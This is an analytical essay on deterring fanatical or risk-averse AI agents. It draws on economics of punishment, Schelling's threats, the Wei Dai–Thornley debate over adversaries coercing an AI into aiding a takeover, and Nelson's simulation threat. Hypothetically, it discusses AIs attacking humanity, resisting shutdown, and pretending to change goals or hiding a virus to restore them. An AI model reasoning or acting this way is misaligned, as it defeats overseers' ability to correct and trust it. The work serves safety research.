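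Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, objected that the policy can badly harm the people it does not deter. Deterring everyone may cost more than it is worth, and those who still offend bear the risk of an enormous fine. If they are risk-averse, that risk harms them far more than a certain fine equal to its average. For the CARA agent with α = 0.01 per dollar and no savings, a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine is about 1,280 times as bad as a certain fine of $100. A society that counts offenders' losses may therefore do better with fines below the maximum, or it could spend more on enforcement so that fewer people offend and bear the risk.

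### Punishing on uncertain evidence

In Becker's basic model, only the guilty are punished. But often a deterrer sees only signs of what someone did, so the obedient may fear punishment too. Economists call the problem of influencing behaviour that nobody can observe "moral hazard". *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999), written in 1975, gives conditions under which a deterrer can almost eliminate the cost of moral hazard.

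An employer may want a worker to make an effort but see only the worker's output, which depends on both effort and luck. Because the worker dislikes risk, a fixed wage would be the cheapest way to pay for the effort, but it gives the worker no reason to make any. Pay that rises with output gives the worker a reason, but it also makes the worker's income uncertain, and the worker will want extra money for that.

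Mirrlees's solution is to pay the fixed wage unless output falls below a very low cut-off, in which case the worker faces a terrible penalty. Such low output could result from bad luck alone, but it is far more likely if the worker has slacked, so the penalty can deter slacking while hardly affecting someone who works hard.

Suppose people who disobey face a 10^−9 probability of a penalty of 10^10 units, and people who obey face a 10^−12 probability of the same penalty. The expected penalty is 10 units for disobeying and 0.01 for obeying. The threat therefore deters anyone who would gain less than 9.99 units by disobeying, while people who obey lose almost nothing in expectation.

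In the notation of the attack inequality, L is the penalty and q₁ and q₀ are its probabilities after disobedience and obedience. If disobedience would gain the agent g, a penalty is just large enough when L(q₁ − q₀) = g. Let R be the likelihood ratio, q₁/q₀. The expected cost to the obedient is then:

q₀L = g/(R − 1)

Severity does not appear on the right-hand side. If the penalty in the example were ten times as large and both probabilities a tenth as large, the expected penalties would still be 10 and 0.01. To protect the obedient better, the deterrer needs evidence that better distinguishes them from the disobedient. Such evidence tends to be rare, so the penalty has to be severe to compensate.

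The table shows how this works for a worker who would gain 10 units by slacking. Luck follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and slacking lowers average output by one standard deviation.

| Cut-off, in standard deviations below a hard worker's average | Chance of penalty if slacking | Chance if working hard | Penalty needed | Expected cost to the hard worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 2.3% | 74 | 1.7 |
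| 4 | 0.13% | 0.0032% | 7,600 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 2.9 × 10^−7 | 9.9 × 10^−10 | 35 million | 0.035 |
| 8 | 1.3 × 10^−12 | 6.2 × 10^−16 | 7.8 trillion | 0.005 |

The employer can make the hard worker's expected loss as small as they like by setting the cut-off low enough. Stole's *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (1993) sketches the proof for a worker who can vary effort by small amounts. The likelihood ratio is here the rate at which extra effort changes an outcome's probability, divided by that probability. For output x, average output a and variance σ², it equals (x − a)/σ², which falls without limit as x falls. The hard worker's expected loss is at most a constant divided by the size of this ratio at the cut-off.

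The result requires utility to have no lower bound and punishments to be able to lower it as far as necessary. Likelihood ratios must also be unbounded, which means that for any number R, some possible outcome must be at least R times as likely after disobedience as after obedience. The abstract of Mirrlees's article refers to bounded utility, which fits this argument only if the bound is an upper bound. Kadan, Reny and Swinkels (2009), in *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems*, confirm that a lower bound on the agent's utility rules out Mirrlees's case.

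Neither condition is necessary if some outcome can happen only after disobedience. The deterrer can then punish that outcome alone, and people who obey run no risk of punishment. A finite penalty is enough, though it must be large if the outcome is rare.

Kadan and colleagues add that Mirrlees's penalties approach the ideal without reaching it. There is no best contract, because any contract can be improved by lowering the cut-off and making the penalty harsher. Stole points out that the employer must also be committed to the contract. If the threat works, the employer knows that every worker who falls below the cut-off worked hard and was very unlucky.

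### Limits on what the deterrer can take

Suppose the employer in the table cannot make the worker more than 50 units worse off. Under the most lenient cut-off that still deters slacking, the employer punishes about 4.6% of hard workers, so each hard worker's expected loss is 2.3 units. If the limit is 26 units, no cut-off deters slacking, because no set of outcomes separates slackers from hard workers well enough.

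The employer can still offer more for good results. Kadan and Swinkels (2004), in *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, studied contracts with a minimum payment, such as a legal minimum wage, and also assumed that likelihood ratios have a limit. If the cheapest contract would otherwise have paid less than the minimum for low output, it now pays exactly the minimum until output passes some threshold, then pays more as output rises, like a salesperson's base salary plus commission. The worker may also earn more than is needed to keep them in the job. A deterrer that cannot threaten a severe enough punishment may therefore have to pay people to comply.

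A limit on how much wealth someone can lose does not always limit how much utility they can lose. Swinkels and Moroni (2014), in *Existence and Non-Existence in the Moral Hazard Problem*, consider workers whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth, so their utility falls without limit as their wealth approaches zero. In principle, an employer could threaten such a worker with any loss of utility by leaving them with a small enough fraction of a cent. But each tenfold reduction in wealth lowers utility by only 2.3 units, so a penalty of 35 million units would require dividing the worker's wealth by ten about 15 million times.

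Debt is a much more effective deterrent for a CARA agent. If the agent has α = 0.01 per dollar and no savings, owing about $2,970 is as bad for it as the 7.8-trillion-unit penalty.

### Why people ignore unlikely punishments

al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010), in *Probability Weighting Functions*, argue that people are not deterred in the way Becker's extreme case predicts, because they tend to ignore very small probabilities. Some of their best evidence concerns insurance. A risk-averse person who maximises expected utility will buy full insurance at a fair price, however unlikely the loss. The economist Howard Kunreuther and colleagues tested this in 1978 by offering people insurance against losses that became larger as they became less likely, so that the expected loss stayed the same. Below a certain probability, far fewer people bought the insurance, even at subsidised prices.

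Red lights provide a test outside the laboratory. Drivers who run them cause about 260,000 accidents a year in the United States, with repair bills of around $520 million. The economist Avner Bar-Ilan calculated from Israeli data that running a light saves at most a minute. Some drivers do it even though the risk of a fatal injury alone should deter a risk-neutral driver who considers dying at least as bad as losing 69.4 days. That threshold implies a chance of death of about one in 100,000 per light.

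Courts, bribes and bankruptcy cannot explain this behaviour, because the drivers inflict the punishment on themselves. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2010) tested the usual explanations for the failure of Becker's proposition against a range of such cases and found none satisfactory. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami also point to people who use mobile phones while driving, and note that only 10–20% of American motorists wore seat belts voluntarily before 1985.

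These examples vary in strength. Most drivers stop at red lights, and those who don't may consider themselves unusually skilful. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami themselves suggest overconfidence as a reason for the reluctance to wear seat belts. An overconfident driver may underestimate a small probability but still give that estimate its full weight. Overconfidence does not explain the results of the insurance experiments, because the researchers told people the probabilities.

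Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011) found that Becker's proposition also holds under the leading alternatives to expected utility theory, rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory. Both replace probabilities with decision weights, and usually give small probabilities more weight than expected utility theory does, which should make rare punishments more frightening. *Hang 'em with probability zero*, an earlier paper (Dhami and al-Nowaihi 2006), found plausible cases in which the proposition fails under prospect theory.

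Al-Nowaihi and Dhami therefore return to an idea in the original 1979 version of prospect theory, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In that version, people simplify a choice before weighing the outcomes, and may drop extremely unlikely ones altogether. If someone drops every chance below one in 100,000, a one-in-a-million chance of punishment will not deter them, however severe it is. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami build this into a theory that still gives extra weight to probabilities that are small but not tiny. They offer it as a description of how people behave and leave open whether that behavior is rational.

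Not everyone behaves this way. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami cite some evidence that people divide into those who attend mainly to the probability of a loss and those who attend mainly to its size, with the first group apparently larger. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein emphasises the opposite error, in which people may react strongly to a vivid, frightening outcome and pay little attention to how unlikely it is. He discusses people who gave up flying and bought gas masks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A deterrer might thus frighten people with a rare punishment by making it vivid, but could not rely only on the punishment's severity weighted by its probability.

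### Certainty and severity

Judges have long held that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Becker showed that, for offenders who maximise expected utility, a 1% increase in the chance of conviction deters more than a 1% increase in the fine only if they like risk. The increase in the fine deters more if they are risk-averse, and the two deter equally if they are risk-neutral.

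Becker cites early studies of seven types of serious crime in the United States, which usually found that the chance of conviction had a larger effect on crime than the severity of punishment. A 10% increase in either generally reduced offences by less than 10%. Suppose, using invented figures consistent with those findings, that a 1% increase in the chance of conviction reduces offences by 0.6%, and a 1% increase in severity reduces them by 0.3%. Halving the chance and doubling the punishment would then raise crime by about 23%. If the same relationship held for much larger changes, making punishment a thousand times rarer and a thousand times harsher would produce about eight times as many offences.

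There is little reason to trust the pattern that far. By Becker's rough figures for 1960, courts convicted someone for about 58% of known murders and 13% of known burglaries, and state prisoners served on average about ten years for murder and two for burglary before their first release. Data from that range are weak evidence for the effect of a one-in-a-million chance of a far worse punishment.

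Later results also depend on the method. Wieclawski (2025) reports that most studies of crime data find that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, while the few laboratory experiments generally find that the size of the fine matters more. Experimenters can tell participants the exact chance of a fine, but offenders have to estimate theirs. Pogarsky cites research showing that offenders revise their estimates after offending or being punished. Someone who commits 1,000 offences at a one-in-a-million risk has a 99.9% chance of never being punished, so experience will seem to confirm that there is no danger. Marchiori similarly argues in *Speeding and Rare Events* that high fines with infrequent speed checks work badly because drivers act as if they will not be fined.

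The death penalty in the United States is a very severe punishment with a low probability. *Executions, Deterrence and Homicide* (2010) calls the evidence for deterrence weak, largely because the country carries out so few executions. Such small numbers make any effect hard to measure, so the lack of clear evidence for one is not good evidence that there is none.

### From people to a fanatical agent

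An agent that ignores chances below one in 100,000 is not fanatical, so the insurance and traffic evidence gives no reason to think that a fanatical agent would ignore a remote punishment. A fanatical agent whose utility has no lower bound fits Becker's extreme case, in which punishment is very severe and very unlikely, better than any human offender does.

Whether certainty or severity matters more depends on the shape of the agent's utility function, as it did with the threats of red paperclips. For an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) facing a $2,000 loss, a 1% larger loss makes the penalty about 22% worse, while a 1% relative increase in its probability makes it 1% worse.

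Becker's offender stands to gain only a modest amount, but a fanatical agent's expected gain may be astronomical. In the earlier example, attacking adds one in a million to the agent's chance of a prize worth 10^15. If attacking also adds 10% to the chance of retaliation, a penalty of 10 billion is enough to deter the agent. If it adds only one in a billion, the penalty has to be 1,000 times the prize, which may be more than any defender can inflict.

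Cutting enforcement is also riskier against an attacker than against a tax evader, because the monitoring that makes retaliation likely may also stop the attack from succeeding. If weaker monitoring makes Δq ten times smaller and Δp ten times larger, the penalty has to be 100 times as large to compensate.

Kaplow's concern about undeterred offenders also becomes more serious, because a fine moves money from one person to another, while astronomical retaliation could destroy things that many others value. A deterrer that faces several agents may not know which of them have a floor on their utility or expect an even larger prize. A threat may restrain most of them and still fail to stop one from attacking, so the deterrer has to accept some chance of carrying out the punishment.

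Mirrlees's result requires evidence of disobedience that is almost never wrong. In the earlier example, the obedient face a penalty of 10^10 with probability 10^−12. Suppose the punishment system also has a one-in-a-billion chance of punishing by mistake, whatever the agent does. The expected penalty rises from 10 to 20 units for the disobedient and from 0.01 to 10.01 for the obedient. The difference is still 9.99, so the threat deters as well as before, but obeying no longer keeps the expected penalty close to zero.

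Such a fault could even make the threat a reason to attack. If attacking had a 60% chance of destroying the punishment system before it could go off for any reason, the expected penalty for attacking would fall from 20 units to 8, which is less than the 10.01 the agent faces if it obeys.

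## What the agent must believe about a threat

A penalty does not deter the agent if it is equally likely after attack and after restraint, even if the agent fears it. Suppose the agent sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10^30 if it attacks, and the same chance if it holds back. Each option carries an expected loss of 10^27, so the losses cancel when the agent compares the options. A penalty a billion times larger would make no difference, because Δq would still be zero.

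A danger the agent cannot affect might still make it more or less willing to take other risks. Forethought points out that this doesn't happen with CARA or risk-neutral agents, whose choices stay the same when every option carries the same additional independent risk.

### What makes the difference

A deterrer acts on what it thinks the agent did. Let d be the chance that it notices a real attack, and f the chance that it sees an attack where there was none. Let e be the chance that it inflicts the penalty if it thinks the agent attacked, and e₀ the chance that it does so if it thinks the agent held back. The penalty then follows an attack with probability de + (1 − d)e₀, and restraint with probability fe + (1 − f)e₀. Subtracting gives:

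Δq = (d − f)(e − e₀)

The first bracket measures how well the deterrer can tell attack from restraint, and the second measures how much its response depends on what it sees. If the deterrer notices 90% of attacks, mistakes restraint for attack 10% of the time, and punishes one perceived attack in a million and nothing else, Δq is 0.8 in a million. If it cannot tell the two apart, Δq is zero even if it always punishes what it takes for an attack. Δq is also zero if it can tell them apart perfectly but is equally likely to punish the agent either way. If the agent thinks the deterrer spares those it fears and destroys those that submit, e₀ is larger than e, and the threat is a reason to attack.

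### Threats left to chance

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling calls it a paradox of deterrence that the threatener's suffering need not matter much, provided the other side believes the threat. But some threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would ruin the threatener too. In a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* on "the threat that leaves something to chance", Schelling (1980) proposed threatening a risk of disaster rather than the disaster itself.

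His simplest example has two people in a boat. If one says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe it. But if the first starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row, because the person rocking it never has to choose to drown. In the ideal version, a country sets up a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if it lands on a particular result. The country shows the Russians that the box will keep running until they meet its demands and that nobody can stop it. The Russians can't hope that the country will lose its nerve, because it has no decision left to make.

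The risk of total war has to be small enough that the defender is willing to create it and large enough to deter the attacker. Suppose each side would lose 10,000 units in a total war, and a successful local attack would lose the defender 50 and gain the attacker 20. The defender would not start a total war to save 50 units, and the attacker knows this. But the defender would accept a risk of up to 0.5% to stop the attack, and a risk of just over 0.2% is enough to stop it. Any risk between those figures works. If the attacker stood to gain 80, deterrence would require a risk of about 0.8%, and the defender would rather give way than accept that.

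Schelling distinguishes deterring an adversary from compelling one to stop something it is already doing. A deterrent threat need only be carried out if the adversary acts, so making it larger than necessary may do no harm. A threat meant to compel often has to create risk immediately, and if that risk is too high, disaster may come before the adversary has had time to comply. A 1% weekly risk leaves time, but it adds up to almost 10% over ten weeks and about 41% over a year.

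Real governments have no such box. Schelling thought they didn't need one, because false alarms, panic, misunderstandings and divided leadership mean that even cautious governments cannot fully control a crisis. He pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery towards the bottom, and nobody on it can tell exactly how much riskier the next step is. Some of this danger exists even in quiet times, but only the extra danger that an adversary's move would create deters the adversary from making it.

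For the same reason, Schelling was wary of the advice to keep the enemy guessing. If the defender is free to decide after an attack, the enemy may guess that the defender will prefer to do nothing. The uncertainty has to come from events that the defender doesn't fully control. A defender also can't raise the risk just by announcing that it was 2% ready for total war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that makes the situation harder to control, such as sending troops.

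### How small the risk can be

If total war were 100 million times worse for both sides in the example, the useful range of risk would run from 2 to 5 chances in 100 billion. Most people would treat both figures as zero, but a fanatical agent whose utility has no lower bound would respond to them as it did to 0.2% and 0.5%. In principle, fanaticism lets the risk shrink without limit, as long as the disaster becomes proportionally worse.

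Deterrence is easier still if only the agent minds the disaster. Humans care little about red paperclips, so an extra one-in-10^21 chance of 5,000 of them would barely matter to humans, but for the CARA agent it would outweigh any possible gain.

In practice, the agent's distrust limits the deterrer's control over Δq. A box might toss 40 fair coins after an attack and inflict the penalty if they all land heads, a chance of about one in a trillion. The agent can inspect the coins but may still think there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody has secretly wired the box to fire after every attack. Its Δq is then about one in a million, and the coins hardly matter. If it instead thinks the box is more likely to be wired to fire after restraint than after an attack, by even one chance in a billion, the box encourages attack.

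Schelling's methods also work less well when the probabilities are this small. An adversary can see troops moving and conclude that the danger has risen from negligible to 1%, but it is hard to think of an action that would show them it had risen from one in a trillion to two in a trillion.

### The exchange over red paperclips

In the discussion of Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs, Wei Dai expected an AI to give in to a foreign adversary who wanted its help in taking over the world, whether the adversary threatened it with a strike on its data centres or with red paperclips. To him, giving in seemed the best way for the AI to reduce its risk of catastrophe.

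Thornley disagreed, arguing that developers can make a matching threat against an AI that simply values resources, because they can take away its wealth if it helps the adversary. Their threat is also easier to believe, because they watch the AI closely, control its salary, and can commit to a policy and build a record of following it. The adversary's message might be one of the developers' own tests. Even a real adversary may fail to notice a refusal or may punish an AI that obeyed, and its strike might not work.

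Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the developers catch and punish 80% of AIs that help the adversary and wrongly punish 1% of those that don't. Suppose the adversary destroys 5% of the AIs that refuse and, by mistake, 2% of those that comply. If punishment and destruction are independent, an AI that complies keeps its wealth about 20% of the time, and one that refuses keeps it about 94% of the time.

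Red paperclips are a harder case, because the developers' power over the AI's salary doesn't match the adversary's threat. Thornley's answer relied on the fact that a CARA agent is almost as keen to soften a disaster as to prevent it. The worst outcome is an unmitigated disaster, which happens only if the adversary carries out its threat and the AI's attempt to soften the damage also fails. The AI therefore gives in if:

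P(execution if it complies) × P(mitigation fails if it complies) < P(execution if it refuses) × P(mitigation fails if it refuses)

Rearranging this produces two ratios:

Adversary's ratio = P(execution if it refuses) ÷ P(execution if it complies)

Developers' ratio = P(mitigation fails if it complies) ÷ P(mitigation fails if it refuses)

The AI gives in if the adversary's ratio is larger than the developers'. The adversary's ratio has the same form as the likelihood ratio in Mirrlees's theory of punishment, and it depends on how closely the adversary's actions follow the AI's. The developers' ratio depends on how closely their payments follow the AI's actions, since the AI would use those payments to soften the disaster. Thornley thought the developers' ratio would very probably be larger. The developers could also promise to offset the damage if the AI reported the threat, and perhaps keep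 the AI's values secret so that an adversary wouldn't know what to threaten.

Wei Dai replied that in this example the developers' ratio is about 1. Whatever the AI does, nobody can mitigate the launch of a million red paperclips followed by the destruction of the Earth. The adversary then needs only a ratio above 1. The chance that it carries out the threat if the AI refuses can be tiny, as long as the chance is even smaller if the AI complies.

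Suppose the AI puts the chance that the threat is carried out at 10^−9 if it refuses and 10^−10 if it complies. An ordinary agent would ignore both chances. If the threat were to take $1 million from a risk-neutral agent, complying would be worth less than a tenth of a cent to it. But the adversary's ratio is 10, and the table shows what that ratio implies for an AI that cares only about avoiding unmitigated disaster.

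| Mitigation fails if AI complies | Mitigation fails if AI refuses | Developers' ratio | Unmitigated disaster if AI complies | Unmitigated disaster if AI refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 10^−10 | 10^−9 | Complies |
| 50% | 10% | 5 | 5 × 10^−11 | 10^−10 | Complies |
| 100% | 5% | 20 | 10^−10 | 5 × 10^−11 | Refuses |

The first row is Wei Dai's case. Thornley accepted the point about mitigation but replied that developers could adopt a standing policy of paying the AI extra for credible evidence that someone is threatening it. Under that policy, mitigation would be much less likely to fail if the AI refused and reported the threat, as in the third row.

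For the CARA agent, 394 blue paperclips make a disaster 51 times less bad, whether it involves 2,000 red ones or a million. The obstacle to mitigation is therefore the destruction of the Earth rather than the number of red paperclips, and the policy works only if the AI is paid in time to spend the money on something that would survive. The payment also has to be large enough. Even if mitigation never failed, $394 could not offset an adversary's ratio above about 51, and a ratio of 1,000 would take at least $691. An AI might also invent threats to collect the money, so the developers would have to be able to check its evidence.

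The two ratios settle the question only if the disaster is severe enough to matter even at these tiny probabilities. With no mitigation, an extra 9 × 10^−10 chance of 2,000 red paperclips lowers the AI's expected utility by about 0.44 units, which a good salary could outweigh. The same chance of 3,000 lowers it by about 9,600 units, which no salary could outweigh.

Wei Dai was right that the adversary needs very little credibility in the ordinary sense. If it punishes only perceived refusals, its ratio is d/f, regardless of e. An adversary that notices 90% of refusals and mistakes 9% of compliant AIs for refusers has a ratio of 10, whether it acts on one perceived refusal in two or one in a billion. It does need good information about the AI's conduct, and Thornley thought the developers had the advantage there.

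Other dangers can also weaken the adversary's position. Suppose the AI already sees a one-in-a-million chance of the same disaster from an unrelated cause. Adding this chance to both probabilities reduces the adversary's ratio from 10 to about 1.0009. The AI now cares mainly about mitigating the disaster it already fears, and even a developers' ratio of 1.01 is enough to make it refuse. But if mitigation is impossible, the background risk doesn't help, since complying still lowers the total risk by 9 × 10^−10.

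### Several threateners

Wei Dai thought that the developers could protect the AI from a threat it couldn't soften only by making the same threat themselves, and that no developer would find this ethically acceptable. Thornley suggested two milder versions.

In the first, the developers threaten to make a small number of red paperclips if they catch the AI working for an adversary. The worst outcome for the AI is then that both parties carry out their threats. Suppose the adversary threatens 3,000 red paperclips at the same odds as before and the developers threaten 500. Because the CARA curve is so steep, 3,500 red paperclips are about 148 times as bad as 3,000. If the developers would carry out their threat half the time when the AI complies with the adversary and one time in a thousand when it refuses, and the two parties act independently, complying is about 6.5 times as bad as refusing.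 A small threat can therefore outweigh a much larger one if the chance of its being carried out depends more on what the AI does.

In the second, the developers send the AI many fake threats and commit to making red paperclips, with some tiny probability, if it gives in to one. Suppose 999 in 1,000 threats are fake, and the developers would carry out the punishment for one in a billion of the fake threats the AI gives in to. From the AI's point of view, giving in to a threat carries about a 10^−9 chance of red paperclips, while refusing carries a 10^−12 chance. If the number of red paperclips is the same in both cases, the AI refuses.

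Thornley wasn't sure developers would accept either idea, and he thought both might prove unnecessary. But he found them less objectionable than copying the adversary's threat, since one involves a small harm and the other an unlikely one. A standing policy of paying for reports seems the better first step, because a mistake in it would cost money rather than bring about the outcome the AI tries to avoid.

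Forethought considers an outsider who tries to hire a risk-averse AI away from its developers. If the AI sees a 51% chance that the developers will pay it $394 and at most a 50% chance that the outsider will pay, it stays with the developers even if the outsider offers the whole universe. The outsider may still be able to sway the AI with a threat, because if the AI's utility has no floor, a larger threat can make up for a lower chance that it will be carried out.

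Suppose two parties make opposite demands of an agent with unbounded linear utility, and each threatens to punish disobedience. The agent obeys the one with the larger product of Δq and L. Either party can freely name a larger penalty to try to win, and the agent's utility function sets no limit on this escalation. Whether it works depends on how fast the agent's credence falls as the threats grow. The agent also has to consider future threats, because if it gives everything it has to the first threatener, it will have nothing left to offer a more credible one.

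### What the deterrer has to supply

A deterrer therefore needs to observe the agent well, respond differently to attack and restraint, and have a record of doing what it said it would. Developers can meet all three conditions when the probabilities involved are ordinary. If they have kept all 1,000 promises they have made, and the AI has no reason to think the next one is different, it can be fairly confident that they break fewer than about 0.3% of their promises, which is reliable enough for a deal over wages.

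Forethought notes that an AI may doubt its developers' evidence because they control almost everything it sees, and that fake offers from developers and users teach it to distrust real ones. This counts against relying heavily on fake threats, since a record of deception could make the AI doubt the developers' promises as well as the adversary's. Forethought suggests keeping certain channels free of fake offers and putting commitments in public records that are hard to forge.

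No record of reasonable length can distinguish a probability of 10^−9 from one of 10^−10. To show by experience alone that the penalty follows compliance less than once in 10 billion cases, the adversary would need about 30 billion cases in which the agent complied and was not penalized. Without that evidence, the adversary's ratio depends on the agent's general theories about who would make such a threat and why. This is bad for the adversary, which cannot prove that its ratio is high, but the developers cannot prove that it is low either.

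Developers would also struggle to find out what the agent believes. One way to measure a probability is to offer bets on it, but a one-in-a-billion chance of any prize, however large, is worth less than a hundred-thousandth of a cent to the CARA agent with no savings. Bets with terrible losses would reveal more, but offering them would mean making threats like the adversary's. The developers could ask the agent, but it might say that threats don't work on it in order to discourage them, or that they do in the hope of extra pay.

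Training doesn't remove developers' uncertainty about how likely an AI thinks a particular threat is. Forethought notes that an AI trained on gambles with stated odds might be cautious at a roulette table but reckless when it considers rebellion, where nobody states the odds. It proposes another method, which ties payments to the rewards an AI earns in training and works without knowing the AI's probabilities. That may shape how the AI treats risk, but it doesn't reveal those probabilities.

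Such estimates can also change without warning. Suppose the AI in the example comes to see a one-in-a-billion chance that the adversary would carry out its threat against an AI that had helped it. The chance of execution after compliance rises from 10^−10 to 1.1 × 10^−9, the adversary's ratio falls from 10 to about 0.9, and the threat becomes a reason to refuse. A human deterrer that relied on equally small probabilities would be just as vulnerable to such a small change in the agent's beliefs, and might not learn that its threat had stopped working until the agent attacked.

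## How the agent can resist such threats, and what they risk

An agent that gives in to tiny chances of disaster is an easy target, and it may try to protect itself. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a stranger who tells a paperclip-maximising AI that he controls our infinite universe. He threatens to launch a cosmic-scale programme to eradicate paperclips unless the AI hands over a tiny amount of resources. They suggest that the AI would comply even if its credence in the threat were only 10^−12. If the resources would have made 1,000 paperclips and complying removes the danger, the AI should comply at that credence if more than 10^15 paperclips are at stake. The stranger can't reduce the number of paperclips below zero, so the threat works only if the AI otherwise expects an astronomical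 number.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the AI might change its own utility function so that giving in to the threat is no longer its best choice. Agents usually have a strong reason not to change their goals. For example, a paperclip maximiser that came to prefer thumbtacks would make fewer paperclips. But the AI may expect more paperclips after the change if other agents will treat it better. For this to work, those agents must be able to see at least part of its utility function, since one that doesn't know about the change will make the threat anyway. The AI must also care how they treat it, so an AI that already dominates all other agents has no such reason to change.

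The obvious change is to give the AI a large disutility for yielding to blackmail, but blackmail is hard to define. If two people must agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing, someone who refuses to take less than $80 looks rather like a blackmailer. Someone who asks for $50 doesn't, and neither does a barista who won't hand over a $3.95 coffee until the customer pays. The AI may also want to keep bribing some enemies to become allies.

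The disutility that the AI assigns to yielding must also be large enough. If it is 10^15 units, the AI will still yield to a threatened loss of 10^30 units with a probability of 10^−12, because the expected loss from refusing is 10^18 units. If the AI's utility has no lower bound, any fixed disutility will be too small for some threat. The disutility would have to grow with the threat, or the AI would have to give threatened harms no weight.

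### Whether the change would also prevent an attack

None of this reduces the AI's interest in very unlikely prizes. The table compares four changes that an agent with unbounded utility could make.

| Change | Very unlikely extortion threats | Very unlikely retaliation | Long-shot attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disutility for yielding to blackmail | Refuses, if the disutility is large enough | Ignores it only if it counts retaliation as blackmail | Still tempting |
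| Floor under utility | Refuses | Ignores it | Still tempting |
| Ceiling on utility | Gives in | Holds back | Not tempting |
| Floor and ceiling | Refuses | Ignores it | Not tempting |

The floor is the worst change for a defender, because the agent is no longer deterred by a tiny chance of terrible retaliation but will still pursue a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Only a ceiling would stop that pursuit, and the agent has little reason to adopt one, because it judges every change by its current utility function. In the earlier example, attacking added a one-in-a-million chance of a prize worth 10^15 units, or a billion units in expectation. An agent that could avoid extortion by a narrower change would not give up those billion units as well.

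Nor does a fanatical agent want a ceiling as protection from muggers who make promises, since it considers paying them a good bet.

The agent might also accept a ceiling, and so give up long shots, to reassure people who would otherwise shut it down. Miller and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a paperclip maximiser expects its programmers to turn it off, so it changes its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. But an agent would serve its old goals even better by pretending to change, or by hiding a virus that later restored them, so people would need evidence of the change that is hard to fake.

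### Nelson's simulation threat

In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested a way to deter a rogue AI that humans cannot stop. Humans publicly promise that if they succeed in building a friendly AI, they will use it to simulate the rogue AIs that might have existed instead. Each simulated AI receives the observations that a real one would have had, so it cannot tell whether it is real or simulated. If it spares humanity, the humans reward it, and if it attacks, they switch it off. A real rogue AI that has read about the promise must then consider that it might be in one of these simulations.

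In 2004, the philosopher Adam Elga described a similar threat against a human villain, Dr. Evil. According to Nelson's *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Elga was not entirely comfortable with his conclusion that Dr. Evil should let the threat deter him. Nelson accepted that any human would dismiss his argument as idiotic, but he thought an AI might not.

In Nelson's worked example, an AI that takes over without regard for humans gets a payoff of 1. If it takes over but leaves them reasonable autonomy, it gets 0.999, and if the simulators switch it off, it gets 0. Let s be the AI's probability that it is in a simulation. Disregarding humans then has an expected payoff of 1 − s, so the AI spares them if s is above 0.001. This threshold is low because the demand is modest. The AI would give up half its payoff only if s were above 50%.

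The example also caps the AI's payoff at 1. In a comment on *Things that could go wrong* (2007), Nelson's list of ways the scheme might fail, Michael Vassar pointed out that an AI might see a small chance of an infinite payoff available only outside a simulation. It would then act as if it were real. Very large finite payoffs have the same effect. Suppose an AI is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, where sparing humans would earn it 1,000 units. If it is real, attacking adds a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 10^15 units. The expected gain from sparing humans is 999 units, while the expected gain from attacking is a million.

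Nelson's own list of AIs that the scheme might not stop includes one that destroys the world before it considers the simulation hypothesis, and one whose programmers have given it an axiom that its world is real. An AI's goals might also refer explicitly to things outside any simulation. Nelson thought humans would have to be pretty lucky for the scheme to work, but that it might be worth trying as a last line of defence.

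One critic objected that a rogue AI would make itself unable to understand such threats before it looked at the outside world. A faithful simulation of it would do the same, so the humans running it would find an AI they could not influence. But the critic also saw that the humans could decide to punish every simulated AI that attacks, whether or not it understands the threat. Making itself unable to understand would then gain the AI nothing. In Nelson's example, an AI that ignores the threat would still get 1 − s and one that heeds it would get 0.999, so ignoring it is better only if s is below 0.001, as before.

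This reply requires humans to keep a burdensome promise after they have won, when it can no longer help them. Vassar doubted that they could commit to that. Nelson tried to make it easier with his "Open Promise". Humans would ask a future AI to find the most useful promise they could have made, and then keep it. The promise could use at most about 0.001% of their resources, and it could not require anyone to do anything they considered blatantly unethical, such as hurting simulated beings.

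A later version of the scheme relies mainly on rewards. An AI that leaves humans alone on Earth loses the use of one planet if it is in the real world and gains ten planets if it is in a simulation. An AI that values planets equally should accept if s, the probability that it is in a simulation, is above 1/11, or about 9%. That is a much higher probability than Nelson needed, but an AI that refuses to yield to threats might still agree to a trade.

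### Why refusing works, and when it fails

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, by Tobias Baumann (not the philosopher who replied to Bostrom), gives a simple case. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, and pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. Both care only about money and value each dollar equally, so Bob should pay if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she will press it otherwise. If the button would instead destroy 10^15 dollars' worth of something he valued, he should pay at any chance above one in a trillion.

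Alice loses $500 if she presses the button and gains nothing from pressing it, so she has no reason to threaten Bob if she is sure he will refuse. If she always presses after a refusal, the threat is worth making only if the chance that Bob will pay is above one in three. Bob can raise that threshold with a button of his own, which in Baumann's example destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it in response, carrying out her threat costs Alice $2,500, and she needs a 71% chance that he will pay.

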